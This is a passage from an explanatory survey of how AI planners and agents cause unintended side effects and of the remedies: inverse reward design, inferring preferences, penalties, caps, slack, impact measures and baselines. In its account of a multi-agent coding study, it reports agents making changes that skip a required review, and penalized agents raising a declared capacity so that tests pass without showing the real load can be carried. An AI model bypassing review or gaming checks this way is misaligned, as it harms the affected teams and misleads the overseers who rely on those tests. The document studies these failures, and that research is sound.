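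The planner also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. In a new town, the route through the puddle takes 8 minutes and the dry route takes 12. If the planner takes the written costs literally, it sends the van through the puddle. It does the same if it averages over the two possibilities, because the puddle route's average cost is 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 10.5 minutes. A risk-averse planner compares the worst plausible cost of each route, 13 minutes for the puddle and 12 for the dry route, and chooses the dry route.

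Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this approach by having a robot plan on a map that contained grass, dirt and lava. The designer's map had contained grass and dirt, and the designer hadn't considered lava. A planner that optimized the reward as written often crossed the lava, while the risk-averse planner generally went around it. The same caution would make the robot avoid a harmless new surface, such as a freshly laid cycle path. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the sum requires a plan for every reward function the designer might have written. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that it doesn't scale to large, complex settings.

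The robot must at least be able to tell the new thing from the old ones. If the van's map doesn't mark puddles, the new town looks like the test town, and the planner has no reason for caution. The result also depends on how carefully the designer chose the function. In the first test town, a designer who forgot about pedestrians would make the planner 95% sure that soaking them is harmless. The planner is inferring the designer's wishes, not those of the pedestrians, who had no part in writing the function.

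### Reading a reward through the user's beliefs

Inverse reward design tries to infer a single true cost function from the written one. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single function can work for both the user and the robot. In their example, a robot can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user mixes up which is which. Any reward that she expects to produce the safe state makes the robot press the wrong switch, and any reward that makes it press the right one looks wrong to her.

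The user still wants the safe state, whichever switch leads to it. The goal of expectation alignment is therefore to recover the outcomes she expected. It treats the reward she specifies as a consequence of those expectations and her beliefs about the robot. It defines a reward as misspecified if at least one of the robot's optimal plans violates an expectation.

To apply the idea, Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user wants the robot to reach some states and avoid others. They also assume that the robot has a model of her beliefs and that she can work out the best plans within that model. She wouldn't have accepted a reward if one of those plans entered a state she wanted to avoid. So only states that none of the plans visits might be forbidden, and only states that all of them visit might be required.

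Imagine a building manager who tells a delivery robot to reach flat 12. She believes the door to the roof terrace is always locked, so she doesn't mention the terrace. As she understands the building, every best plan uses the corridor. The robot knows that the terrace door opens and that crossing the terrace is faster. It lists the terrace as possibly forbidden, and the corridor and flat 12 as possibly required.

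The planner then looks for a real route that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If the corridor is clear, the robot takes it without asking. If builders have blocked the corridor, no such route exists, so the planner finds the route that breaks these provisional rules least and asks about the states involved. The robot might ask the manager whether it has to avoid the terrace, or whether it has to pass through the corridor. Each answer confirms or removes a rule, and the planner tries again.

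Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this in five kinds of grid world, using simulated users with false beliefs about the map. The robot asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the problem, with the highest average on a grid of 121 squares. It needed less than four minutes of computation. A modified version of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but that version didn't calculate probabilities and couldn't ask questions, so the comparison is weak evidence against the original method.

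The method guarantees that its final plan satisfies the user's expectations, but only if the model of her beliefs is accurate. In the experiments, the robot received that model in advance. If the manager learned last week that the terrace door opens, a robot with the old model will misinterpret her silence about the terrace. The robot must also be able to tell harmful states from harmless ones. If a neighbor sleeps on the terrace in the afternoon, the manager's permission to cross it doesn't show that the neighbor agrees.

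### Reading preferences from the surroundings

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that requires no questions, corrections or demonstrations. The robot infers what people cared about from the state in which they left the world. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that this assumes people have typically already arranged an environment to suit themselves.

The calculation considers every history that could have led to the present state s₀:

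P(θ | s₀) ∝ P(θ) Σ P(τ | θ),

where θ describes people's preferences and the sum covers each past trajectory τ that ends in s₀. Suppose a robot enters a room where an intact vase stands in the middle of the shortest path to the door. If the residents didn't care about the vase, it would have a 90% chance of surviving each day. If they walked around it, the chance would be 99.9%. After 30 days, the chance that it is still intact is 0.9³⁰, or 4%, in the first case and 97% in the second. A robot that began with no opinion should now be 96% sure that the residents care about the vase.

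The robot's confidence should depend on how long people have lived with the arrangement. If they moved in five days ago, the vase had a 59% chance of surviving if they didn't care about it and a 99.5% chance if they did, so the robot should be only 63% sure that they care. The robot also needs to know how people behave and what their actions do, since a vase on a high shelf would survive whether or not anyone cared about it. A robot whose state has no variable for the vase can't use this evidence.

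The state of the world can also be out of date. A family that has just had a baby may want silence in the afternoon, but the furniture won't show it. A more serious bias is that surroundings reflect the preferences of the people who were able to shape them. A building with steps at the entrance and no ramp is probably what its owners wanted, or at least accepted. A robot that treats the entrance as a record of everyone's preferences will conclude that step-free access matters little, although the people who need it may never have been able to get in. The health care algorithm made a similar mistake when it used patients' bills to estimate their needs.

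## Adding a cost that can be named

Once someone has identified a missing cost, the designer has to decide how the planner should weigh it against the task. The designer can assign the harm a penalty, cap it, or rank it below the task and let the planner sacrifice some task performance to reduce it. Suppose a planner that counts only minutes is choosing between three plans for a delivery van's round. It picks plan A, which takes 100 minutes and splashes eight pedestrians, over plan B, which takes 108 minutes and splashes two, and plan C, which takes 115 minutes and splashes nobody.

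### Price, cap and slack

Let T be a plan's task cost and D the damage it does, measured here in minutes and splashed pedestrians. With a price of λ per unit of damage, the planner minimizes

T + λD.

With a cap of α, it minimizes T among the plans that satisfy

D ≤ α.

With a slack of ε, it first finds the lowest possible task cost, T*, and then minimizes D among the plans that satisfy

T ≤ (1 + ε)T*.

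A 10% slack allows the van up to 110 minutes, which rules out C. The planner then picks B because it does less damage than A. If the planner instead adds a fixed penalty in minutes for each splash, A and B tie at 8/6 ≈ 1.33 minutes per splash, because B takes eight minutes longer and causes six fewer splashes. B and C tie at 7/2 = 3.5, because C takes seven minutes longer than B and causes two fewer splashes. A cap of zero splashes leaves only C.

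| Plan | Task cost | Damage | Prices that select it | Caps that select it | Slacks that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 8 | Below 1.33 | 8 or more | Under 8% |
| B | 108 | 2 | 1.33 to 3.5 | 2 to just under 8 | 8% to just under 15% |
| C | 115 | 0 | Above 3.5 | Under 2 | 15% or more |

Some plans never rank first, whatever the penalty per splash. Suppose a fourth plan takes 112 minutes and splashes one person. At a penalty of 3.5 minutes per splash, B and C both total 115 and the new plan totals 115.5. At any other penalty, B or C beats it by more. A cap of one splash or a slack of 12% would select it.

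A price suits harm that someone pays to repair, such as brake wear, because each unit of damage costs about the same and the figure can be looked up. A cap suits a limit that the planner has no authority to trade away, such as a legal noise limit. Slack suits mild harm when users know how much delay they will accept but can't put a price on the harm, such as getting a coat wet.

Slack is the wrong choice for safety-critical harm because it puts the task ahead of preventing harm. With a 5% slack, the van has 105 minutes and the planner picks A. If D counted injuries instead of wet coats, the planner would still accept eight injuries to avoid an eight-minute delay. For this reason, Saisubramanian and colleagues call their own slack method unsuitable for safety-critical effects. A cap works better, or the designer can reverse the order, so that the planner minimizes harm first and uses the task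 cost only to break ties. Under either rule, the planner must be allowed to abandon the task, since it may find no plan that is safe enough.

The designer also has to say whether a cap applies to every run or to the average across runs. A cap of 0.1 injuries on average permits a plan with a 1% chance of injuring ten people.

### How accurate the price has to be

Suppose a splash is as bad as a two-minute delay. The true totals are then 116 minutes for A, 112 for B and 115 for C, and the planner chooses B for any penalty between 1.33 and 3.5 minutes per splash. With a penalty of 1 it chooses A, which is 4 minutes worse than B, and with a penalty of 5 it chooses C, which is 3 minutes worse. A designer can therefore calculate where the choice changes before spending money on a precise estimate. Often it's enough to ask the people affected whether they would accept eight more minutes on the round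 to avoid splashing six pedestrians.

The right penalty for a splash also depends on the units of the task cost. If an engineer converts the van's times from minutes to seconds but leaves the penalty at 2, a splash counts the same as a two-second delay and the planner goes back to plan A. A percentage slack avoids this problem, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many minutes a splash is worth. But it still trades time against splashes, at a rate that varies from round to round. On the original round, a 10% slack rules out C, which would prevent the last two splashes by adding seven minutes. On another round, where the options are 100 minutes with two splashes and 110 minutes with one, the same slack leads the planner to take ten extra minutes to prevent one splash.

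Combining several kinds of harm, such as splashes, noise and scratched paint, into a single penalty requires deciding how much each counts relative to the others. Setting a separate limit on each harm avoids this, but every added limit makes it more likely that no plan satisfies them all.

### Costs beyond the horizon

A planner leaves out even a known cost if it falls beyond the planning horizon. The machine in the earlier example needs either a $100 service now or a $300 repair in month 12, so a planner with a six-month horizon skips the service. The designer can include the repair by extending the horizon to twelve months. This needs no new cost terms, but it takes more computation and requires forecasts for the extra months.

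The designer can instead keep the six-month horizon and add a terminal cost, which is a charge for the condition in which a plan leaves things. The planner then minimizes

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H + V(s_H),

where c₁ to c_H are the costs within the horizon and V(s_H) is an estimate of all later costs from the final state s_H. An unserviced machine at month six has a V of $300, so skipping costs $300 and servicing costs $100. If V is accurate for every final state, the short-horizon planner makes the same choices as one that counts costs to the end. The state representation has to record the condition of the machine, and somebody has to put a value on each condition.

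A third way is to add the future cost to the action that causes it, so that skipping the service adds $300. This works best when each action adds a known amount of wear. The designer should use only one of these methods for each cost, so that the planner doesn't count it twice.

### Charging a battery for its wear

Grid batteries show what such a charge can do. Their owners charge them when electricity is cheap and sell the energy when it is expensive, and every cycle uses up some of the battery's life. *Co-Optimizing Distributed Energy Resources in Linear Complexity under Net Energy Metering* (2022) prices this wear, for each unit of energy that enters or leaves the battery, at

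χ = χ_B / (2N(s̄ − s)).

The formula spreads the cost of replacing the battery, χ_B, over all the energy that will pass in or out during its life, which is calculated from the number of cycles it lasts, N, and its usable capacity, s̄ − s. A battery that costs $200,000 to replace, lasts 4,000 cycles and holds 1 megawatt-hour has a wear price of $25 per megawatt-hour in or out, or $50 for a full cycle.

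Suppose the market offers two trades a day, one that earns $90 and one that earns $30, and each uses a full cycle. With the wear price included, the planner makes only the $90 trade instead of both.

| | Wear left out | Wear priced at $50 a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Income per day | $120 | $90 |
| Battery life | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| Income over the battery's life | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| Profit after paying for the battery | $40,000 | $160,000 |
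| Profit per day | $20 | $40 |

The planner that ignores wear earns more every day until the battery fails, so the mistake doesn't show in its daily figures. These sums leave out interest, energy losses and the aging that happens even when the battery is idle.

The same paper shows how a wear price fits into a terminal value. A planner that schedules a battery for one day needs a reason not to leave it empty at midnight, so the model gives each stored unit a salvage value γ. If a fraction τ of the energy survives charging, storing one unit gains γτ. Including wear reduces this to

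γτ − χ.

With γ at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour and τ at 0.95, including a χ of $0.025 lowers the gain from $0.19 to $0.165. For a household that can sell its spare solar power for $0.17, this changes the better choice from storing the power to selling it.

One flat price is an approximation, because wear isn't always proportional to the energy moved. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets*, instead use a piecewise linear cost, with a price that changes from one segment to the next. They designed it to follow the aging mechanism closely while still fitting the software that runs electricity markets, and they tested it on a battery trading in the New England markets. Suppose a full cycle causes three times as much wear as a half cycle. If a full cycle costs $50, a half cycle costs $16.67, but a flat price would put it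 at $25. The planner would then turn down a half-cycle trade worth $20, which it would correctly accept if the cost had two segments.

A planner can model wear accurately and still price it wrongly. Using a cycle today loses the owner the income that cycle could have earned later, which the purchase price doesn't determine. Suppose the battery's site lease ends in five years, after which the battery is worthless. At $50 a cycle, the planner makes one trade a day, earns $164,250 over the lease and leaves 2,175 cycles unused. With no wear price, it makes both trades each day and earns $219,000 while staying within the 4,000 cycles, so the standard charge reduces income by a quarter. If the charge is too low, the planner wears the battery out on poor trades before better ones come along.

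*Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging* (Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues, 2024) reports that such mismatches can reduce profit by 30% to 50% compared with the best case. A perfect model of aging doesn't solve the problem, because the error is in the value placed on the battery's remaining life. Estimating that value with a moving average brought revenue closer to the maximum, provided that the price forecasts were reliable.

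### Harm that depends on a sequence

Some harm builds up over a run, so a fixed cost per action can't represent it. Suppose people on a street tolerate two splashes a trip, but a third leads to a complaint as bad as a 30-minute delay. The van passes five puddles and saves two minutes at each by driving fast. The best plan is to drive fast through two of them, saving four minutes. If each splash costs less than two minutes, the planner drives fast through all five, saving ten minutes but causing the complaint, and if each costs more, it slows down for all five and saves nothing. A planner that counts splashes can add a 30-minute cost to the third and find the best plan.

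*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to learn this kind of memory from examples. People label whole runs as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. A program then fits a finite state controller, a small machine that is always at one of a few nodes and moves between them as it receives observations. For the car, the observations are whether there is a puddle, whether pedestrians are near, whether the speed is high and whether the trip is over. The controller predicts the severity of the harm from the node it has reached at the end of the trip and the last observation. The planner then treats each combination of a world state and a node as a separate state, so an eight-node controller multiplies the number of states by eight.

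In one test, a robot pushes a box across a room with a rug. Dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counts as mild harm, and dirtying more counts as severe. A controller with eight nodes learned from 75 labeled runs and classified 91% of 305 new runs correctly, compared with 67% for a controller with four nodes. A designer still had to choose the observations, and the training labels contained no errors.

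Srivastava and colleagues combine a cap on each category of harm with a slack on the task. With both caps at zero and a slack of 20% or 25%, the robot did no harm in 10,000 simulated runs. With a slack of 15%, the program found no plan. The van would also have no plan with a zero cap and a 10% slack, since C is too slow and B splashes two people. When the two limits conflict, a person has to decide which one to relax.

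They also found a flaw in an earlier method, described in a survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, that divides the total slack among the states. With a total slack of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, each state gets (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05. Wrapping the box in a protective sheet uses all 5 at once, so the robot could never do it, even though the total slack was enough. The robot therefore dirtied the rug even with a perfect model of the harm. The new method lets the planner use the whole slack in a single state, and with it the robot wrapped the box.

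### Changing the surroundings

Wrapping the box is something the robot does. The owner could put a sheet over the rug instead, without touching the planner. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, develop this into a procedure. The robot plans as usual and shows a person a few sample runs. The person estimates the harm and picks the change to the surroundings that has the highest value of

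reduction in harm − cost of the change.

The robot plans again, and the person undoes the change if the robot can no longer do its task within the slack or if the harm hasn't decreased.

In the box-pushing test, crossing the rug carries a penalty of 5. Per unit of area, a sheet costs 0.2 and removing the rug costs 0.4. For a rug of ten units, the sheet is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and removal is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so the person buys the sheet. If the robot has no variable for the rug, the sheet can't affect its plan, so nobody has to retest the planner. Changing the environment also helps when the robot couldn't learn about the rug from feedback, or when the rug covers the whole floor and no route avoids it. In the simulations, the person needed to see at most five sample runs to find a change that prevented the harm.

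People seem willing to make such changes. In online surveys with 180 valid responses each, 74% said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 64% of those said they would pay $10 for it. These answers are stated intentions about imaginary robots. The approach requires surroundings that the user is free to alter and a planner that rarely changes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein restrict it to harm that isn't safety-critical.

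The person's formula can also leave things out. In a driving test, a car that hits a shallow pothole at speed incurs a penalty of 2. Filling the pothole costs 2, and lowering the speed limit costs 0.5. For 100 cars, filling is worth 200 − 2 = 198 and the lower limit is worth 200 − 0.5 = 199.5, so the formula favors the lower limit. But driving slowly delays each car by at least one unit of time, or at least 100 units in all. The slack limits each driver's delay, but the formula doesn't count that delay.

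### A penalty for harmful favors

A language-model agent's instructions can state a cost for side effects. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) compared stating a cost with telling agents what they had broken. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One needs a change to a file that the other owns, and the rules say that such changes go through a reviewer. The reviewer has stopped responding, so the owner can help only by making the change without review, which the paper calls a favor. In every task of this comparison, the obvious change breaks an absent team's software, while a more careful change does not. For example, the owner can raise a page-size limit for every service, or add a separate limit for the service that needs it.

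The agents normally earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. In the penalty condition, they also lost 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed, and received a running record of their losses. In the two feedback conditions, they instead received a report after each task listing the failed tests, the error messages and the files responsible. The more detailed version also identified the exact edit. Each condition had 200 tasks, so the percentages convert into approximate counts.

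| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Favors that did harm | Harmful favors | Safe favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Report of broken tests | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Report with the exact edit | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favors. Safe help increased because many owners switched to the careful change, but others stopped helping, and help fell overall. In one task, the owner added a safe setting when there was no penalty. With the penalty, it only endorsed the same proposal, and the requester kept appealing to the absent reviewer.

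The detailed report led to 33 more favors than the penalty and two more harmful ones. It is better unless one harmful favor does as much damage as 16 or 17 favors do good. The difference of two harmful favors is too small to rely on, since each condition had only 20 sequences of ten tasks and the paper gives no margins of error for these results.

The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of information. The penalty record showed agents how many of the absent team's tests had failed, and agents in the feedback conditions had instructions to take failures that affected other teams into account. All the agents in this comparison ran on one model, GPT-6-Luna. In the paper's main experiment, at most 1.4% of the favors by Claude-Sonnet-5.5 did harm on such tasks, so a penalty could have prevented little harm by that model.

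Choudhury and colleagues also tried something closer to a cap by telling agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed. Favors stopped completely, but the requesters couldn't finish without the owner's file. Keeping the reviewer available worked better. Like the sheet over the rug, this changed the agents' surroundings instead of their costs. In a separate run of 100 tasks, favors fell from 54% to zero and the requesters' success rose from 54% to 93%.

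### Penalties during training

A penalty in the instructions works only if the agent acts on it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) builds penalties into training instead. It uses a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four attempts all fail, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing. If one of them also deletes a database and loses a point, the average becomes −0.25. That attempt is then 0.75 below the average and the other three are 0.25 above it, so the agent learns to avoid the deletion even though every attempt failed.

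The method checks each action against a fixed set of rules and attaches a penalty to any action that breaks one. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained only on task success broke 3.71 rules per run, while one trained with the penalty broke 0.66. The penalized model also took more productive actions, about 13 per run instead of 4, so it didn't break fewer rules by doing less. But the two versions solved only 12% and 10% of the tasks, so the test can't show whether the penalty would hold back an agent that usually succeeds.

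A penalty can lead an agent to do nothing, and the method has four design rules that address this. The first is to penalize specific actions rather than a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by never acting. The others are to keep the reward for completing the task, pair each penalty with a credit for the right action, and make sure the agent sometimes tries that action in training. In a theorem-proving test, agents penalized for errors but not rewarded for success stopped solving problems in all three runs. In another test, an agent had to request access before it could write to a file. It never made the request by chance, so no reward could reinforce it, but a single demonstration solved the problem.

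A penalty can also stop an agent from acting when the task has a reward. If plan C didn't exist and cancelling the round was as bad as 150 minutes of driving, any penalty above (150 − 108)/2 = 21 minutes per splash would keep the van at the depot. A penalty that high is probably a mistake for wet coats, but staying at the depot may be right if the side effect is injuries.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

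Even a correct price can make the outcome worse, as the van's switch to the back streets showed, and the new harm may fall on different people. At a price of two minutes per splash, the van switches from A, with a total of 116, to B, with a total of 112. Suppose B avoids the puddles by driving past a hospital at night, and the cost model leaves out noise. If the noise is as bad as a ten-minute delay, B's true total is 122, 6 more than A's. The people on the puddled street gain the equivalent of 12 minutes, but the patients lose 10 and the round takes 8 minutes longer. By the reversal condition, B is the better choice only if the noise is equivalent to less than the 4-minute advantage the planner calculates for B.

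Saisubramanian and Zilberstein saw this kind of displacement when their simulated robot learned from a person's disapproval. After the person rejected an action, the robot sometimes replaced it with one at least as harmful, because it had no feedback on actions the person hadn't seen. Predicting which other actions the person would reject reduced the harm.

With language-model agents, the harm can move from a number that a test checks to something in the world that the test doesn't check. In one of the tasks that Choudhury and colleagues describe, several services share a message queue, and an owner gave one of them a larger share, which slowed the others. Under the penalty, the agents made the same change but also raised the queue's declared capacity from 1,200 to 1,680, and the absent team's tests passed. Choudhury and colleagues note that nothing showed the real equipment could carry the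 extra load. If it couldn't, the other services would still slow down unless somebody bought more equipment.

Saisubramanian and colleagues list as an open question how to ensure that removing one side effect doesn't create new risks. A designer can reduce the danger by penalizing the harm itself instead of one way of causing it. For example, a penalty for each person disturbed would cover both the splashes and the noise, if the planner could predict both. The designer can also compare the old and new plans to see whether anything the sensors record got worse, including quantities the cost model leaves out. That comparison would reveal the noise only if there were a microphone near the hospital.

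## Limiting effects that nobody listed

With every correction so far, somebody has to think of a harm, such as splashing, before a designer can penalize it, cap it or teach a robot to recognize it. An impact penalty needs no list of harms. It penalizes a robot for changing the world, or for changing what people and machines can still achieve in it, relative to a baseline. This gives the robot a reason to leave a neighbor's bicycle alone even if its designer never thought of bicycles. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people get better results from a robot that holds unlisted attributes steady, which gives this idea some theoretical support. But the penalty also applies to harmless and welcome changes, so most of the research concerns which changes to count and how heavily.

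### Changed facts, broken routines and blocked goals

Klassen and colleagues define three kinds of side effect for symbolic planners. The simplest is a fluent side effect, where a fluent is a fact that can become true or false. A plan's fluent side effects are the facts that are true at the end but were neither true at the start nor part of the goal, plus the facts that were true at the start but are false at the end. Suppose a robot's goal is "cup on table", and it takes the cup from a cupboard and leaves the cupboard open and the light on. The plan has three fluent side effects, because the cupboard is now open, the light is now on, and "cup in cupboard" is now false. No plan could avoid the last one, so it adds the same amount to every plan and doesn't affect the choice.

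Counting changed facts gives an open cupboard the same weight as a broken vase. The other two measures are based on how a change affects other agents. A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached a goal from the starting state but can't after the plan. A policy side effect occurs when a routine that would have reached the goal no longer works, even if another way remains. In the shared kitchen from earlier, a cook who uses the last egg causes a goal side effect for a roommate who wants an omelette. A cook who puts the pan in a different cupboard causes only a policy side effect, because the roommate's usual routine fails but she can still look for the pan.

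To score a plan, the designer lists goals that other agents might have, gives each a weight w, and adds up the weights of the goals that the plan blocks:

score = Σ w(g, i) × [agent i can no longer reach goal g],

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the next person in the kitchen will want an omelette with probability 0.6, pancakes with probability 0.1 or toast with probability 0.3. A dinner that uses the last egg blocks the omelette and the pancakes and scores 0.7, while one that uses the last of the bread scores 0.3. With probabilities as weights, the score is the chance that the next person can't make what they want, so the planner uses the bread.

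### Turning side effects into action costs

An ordinary cost-minimizing planner can find the plan with the lowest score once a program has rewritten the problem. For fluent side effects, the program adds an action called "end", which is available only when the task is done. After "end", the planner can take only bookkeeping actions, and it must take one for each fact outside the goal. That action is "unchanged", with a cost of 0, if the fact has its initial value, and "changed", with a cost of 1, if it doesn't. If 20 facts lie outside the goal and the plan has altered 3 of them, the bookkeeping adds a total cost of 3. The plan with the lowest cost is therefore the one that changes the fewest facts outside the goal.

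For blocked goals, the rewritten problem makes a copy of the state at the end of the task. The planner then plays the part of each other agent in turn, starting from the copied state and using only that agent's actions. It pays nothing if it reaches the agent's goal and pays the goal's weight if it gives up. For broken routines, the program works backward through the other agent's plan. A step can lead to a set of facts φ only if it deletes none of them and the state before it contains

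(φ minus the facts that the step adds) together with the step's preconditions.

If a raccoon's last step is from a path to a fountain, then before that step the raccoon must be on the path and the fountain's square must be passable. The program works out the conditions for each earlier step in the same way, and the planner incurs a penalty only if none of the resulting conditions holds.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, prove that the lowest-cost plans for the rewritten problem match the plans with the lowest scores. The task's own actions have zero cost in that problem, so the planner will take any detour, however long, to preserve one fact or one goal. This avoids having to weigh side effects against the task, but an operator who cares about fuel has to add its cost back and then decide how much it matters relative to side effects.

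The main test used the oil-leaking truck described earlier, which can clean up to three squares on its way to the factory. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon a fountain.

| | Standard plan | Fewest changed facts | Fewest broken routines | Fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | 17 | 13 | – | – |
| Broken routines | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Blocked goals | 3 | 3 | – | 1 |
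| Planning time (seconds) | 0.5 | 20.2 | 6.5 | 38.0 |

The plan that changed the fewest facts still blocked all three goals. In another test problem, robots paint floor tiles and can't stand on painted ones. There, a plan that cut the number of changed facts from 6 to 2 blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open. A count of changes can therefore be a poor guide to harm even when the planner minimizes it perfectly.

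Across all 12 test problems, planning to preserve other agents' routines reduced the number of broken routines from 46 to 17. Planning to preserve their goals left a goal blocked only in the truck problem, but the standard plans had blocked a goal in just five problems, three of which were versions of the same warehouse. Preserving goals may not account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 38 seconds, because the goal-preserving problems needed a different planning program. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in the warehouse by adding irrelevant ones, rewriting the problem took about 50 seconds instead of 0.9. They blame a simple implementation that writes out every action for every object.

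The scores also account for only one future goal at a time. Suppose a cook uses one of the last two eggs. Either of two roommates could still make a one-egg omelette, so the plan blocks neither goal considered alone, but they can't both make one.

### Penalizing lost options

Researchers have developed related penalties for Markov decision processes. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2019, charges a robot for making states harder to reach. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It equals γⁿ if the robot needs n steps, where γ is a discount factor, and 0 if the robot can't get there. If s is the current state, b the baseline state and N the number of states,

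penalty = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, y) − R(s, y), 0),

where the sum covers every state y. Only losses count, so making one state easier to reach can't make up for putting another out of reach.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, replaces the list of states with auxiliary rewards, which stand for goals that the robot isn't pursuing but could pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the robot could collect if it took action a in state s. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the adjusted reward as

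r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

where a₀ is a do-nothing action and λ is the penalty weight. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty the same if someone multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by ten. The absolute value means that gains count as well as losses, so the robot also pays for acquiring new abilities. The reasoning behind the method is that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on what people really want.

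Krakovna and colleagues put the idea in the form of a bonus in 2020. When the robot finishes its task, it earns credit for each task it might get next, according to the probability of that task, F(i), and how well the robot could do it from the current state, Vᵢ(s). A robot that earned this credit without any limit might rearrange the house to suit itself, so it gets credit only for what an idle robot could also have achieved. If actions have certain outcomes, the bonus is

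β Σ F(i) min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(b)),

where β is its weight. Because min(x, y) = y − max(y − x, 0), this equals

β Σ F(i) Vᵢ(b) − β Σ F(i) max(Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s), 0).

If the baseline doesn't depend on the robot's actions, neither does the first sum. The second sum is relative reachability with tasks in place of states and their probabilities in place of 1/N. With such a baseline, the bonus and the penalty rank plans identically when every possible next task is to reach some state and all the tasks are equally likely.

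### A box in the corner

Suppose a robot has to cross a storeroom with a box in the way. Pushing the box aside takes 6 moves but leaves it stuck in a corner, because the robot can push but not pull. Going around the box takes 10 moves. For simplicity, assume that only three later tasks matter, that each is worth 0.9ⁿ if it would take n more moves, and that the baseline is a robot that stays where it is.

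| Later task | Robot stays put | After pushing the box | After going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box to the door | 8 moves: 0.430 | Impossible: 0 | 12 moves: 0.282 |
| Push the box into the corner | 5 moves: 0.590 | Already done: 1 | 7 moves: 0.478 |
| Return to the charger | 4 moves: 0.656 | 4 moves: 0.656 | 4 moves: 0.656 |

Under relative reachability, pushing the box has a penalty of (0.430 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.143. Going around leaves the box untouched but still has a penalty of (0.148 + 0.112 + 0)/3 = 0.087, because the robot ends up farther from the box. Going around takes four extra moves, so the robot chooses it only if the penalty weight is above 4/(0.143 − 0.087), or about 70.

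Attainable utility preservation also counts the change of 0.410 in the corner task, although that task has become easier. If the whole plan counts as one action, pushing has a penalty of (0.430 + 0.410)/1.676 = 0.50 and going around has a penalty of 0.260/1.676 = 0.16. The robot then goes around at any weight above about 12. The future-task bonus is 0.42 for pushing and 0.47 for going around. Apart from rounding, this difference equals the one between the two reachability penalties, so the bonus also needs a weight of about 70 to make the robot go around.

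A small change in the discount factor matters just as much. If γ is 1, reachability measures only whether a task is possible, and the penalties are 1/3 and 0. The necessary weight then falls from 70 to 12, even though the storeroom is the same.

### What to measure change against

The baseline affects the robot's behavior as much as the measure of change does. The starting state is the easiest baseline because the robot only has to record it. However, Klassen and colleagues quote a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that an agent penalized for differences from the starting state would resist every other source of change, including nature and other people. If a resident picks up a sandwich during the robot's shift, the missing sandwich counts against the robot, which then has a reason to take it back. Klassen and colleagues can use the starting state safely because in their problems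 nobody else acts until the plan is finished.

An inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the robot had never acted. If a resident eats a sandwich, they would have eaten it anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead the robot to undo the benefit of its own task. In an example from the work on relative reachability, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break unless the robot lifts it off. If the robot earns 10 points for the rescue and loses 2 if the final state differs from the baseline, it can collect the 10 points and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase is broken in the baseline, so letting it break avoids the penalty.

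At each step, a stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of the robot's next action with the result of doing nothing from the current state. Once the robot has lifted the vase off the belt, doing nothing would leave the vase intact, so the robot gains nothing by breaking it.

| Situation | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident takes a sandwich | The robot has a reason to take it back | No penalty | No penalty |
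| The robot saves a vase | Little or no penalty | The robot has a reason to let it break afterward | One penalty, for the rescue |
| The robot leaves a tap running and the sink overflows an hour later | Penalty for the flood | Penalty for the flood | No penalty for the flood |

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects, such as the flood from the running tap. When the robot opens the tap, the two worlds differ only by a little water. A moment later the running tap is part of the baseline, so the overflow counts as something that would have happened anyway. If the robot's model is good enough to predict the flood, a designer can deal with this by simulating both worlds for an hour with the robot idle and comparing them at the end. The stepwise baseline also gives the robot no reason to tidy up after itself. A robot that opens the front door on its way out is penalized once, and closing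 the door later would count as another change.

### Tests and over-caution

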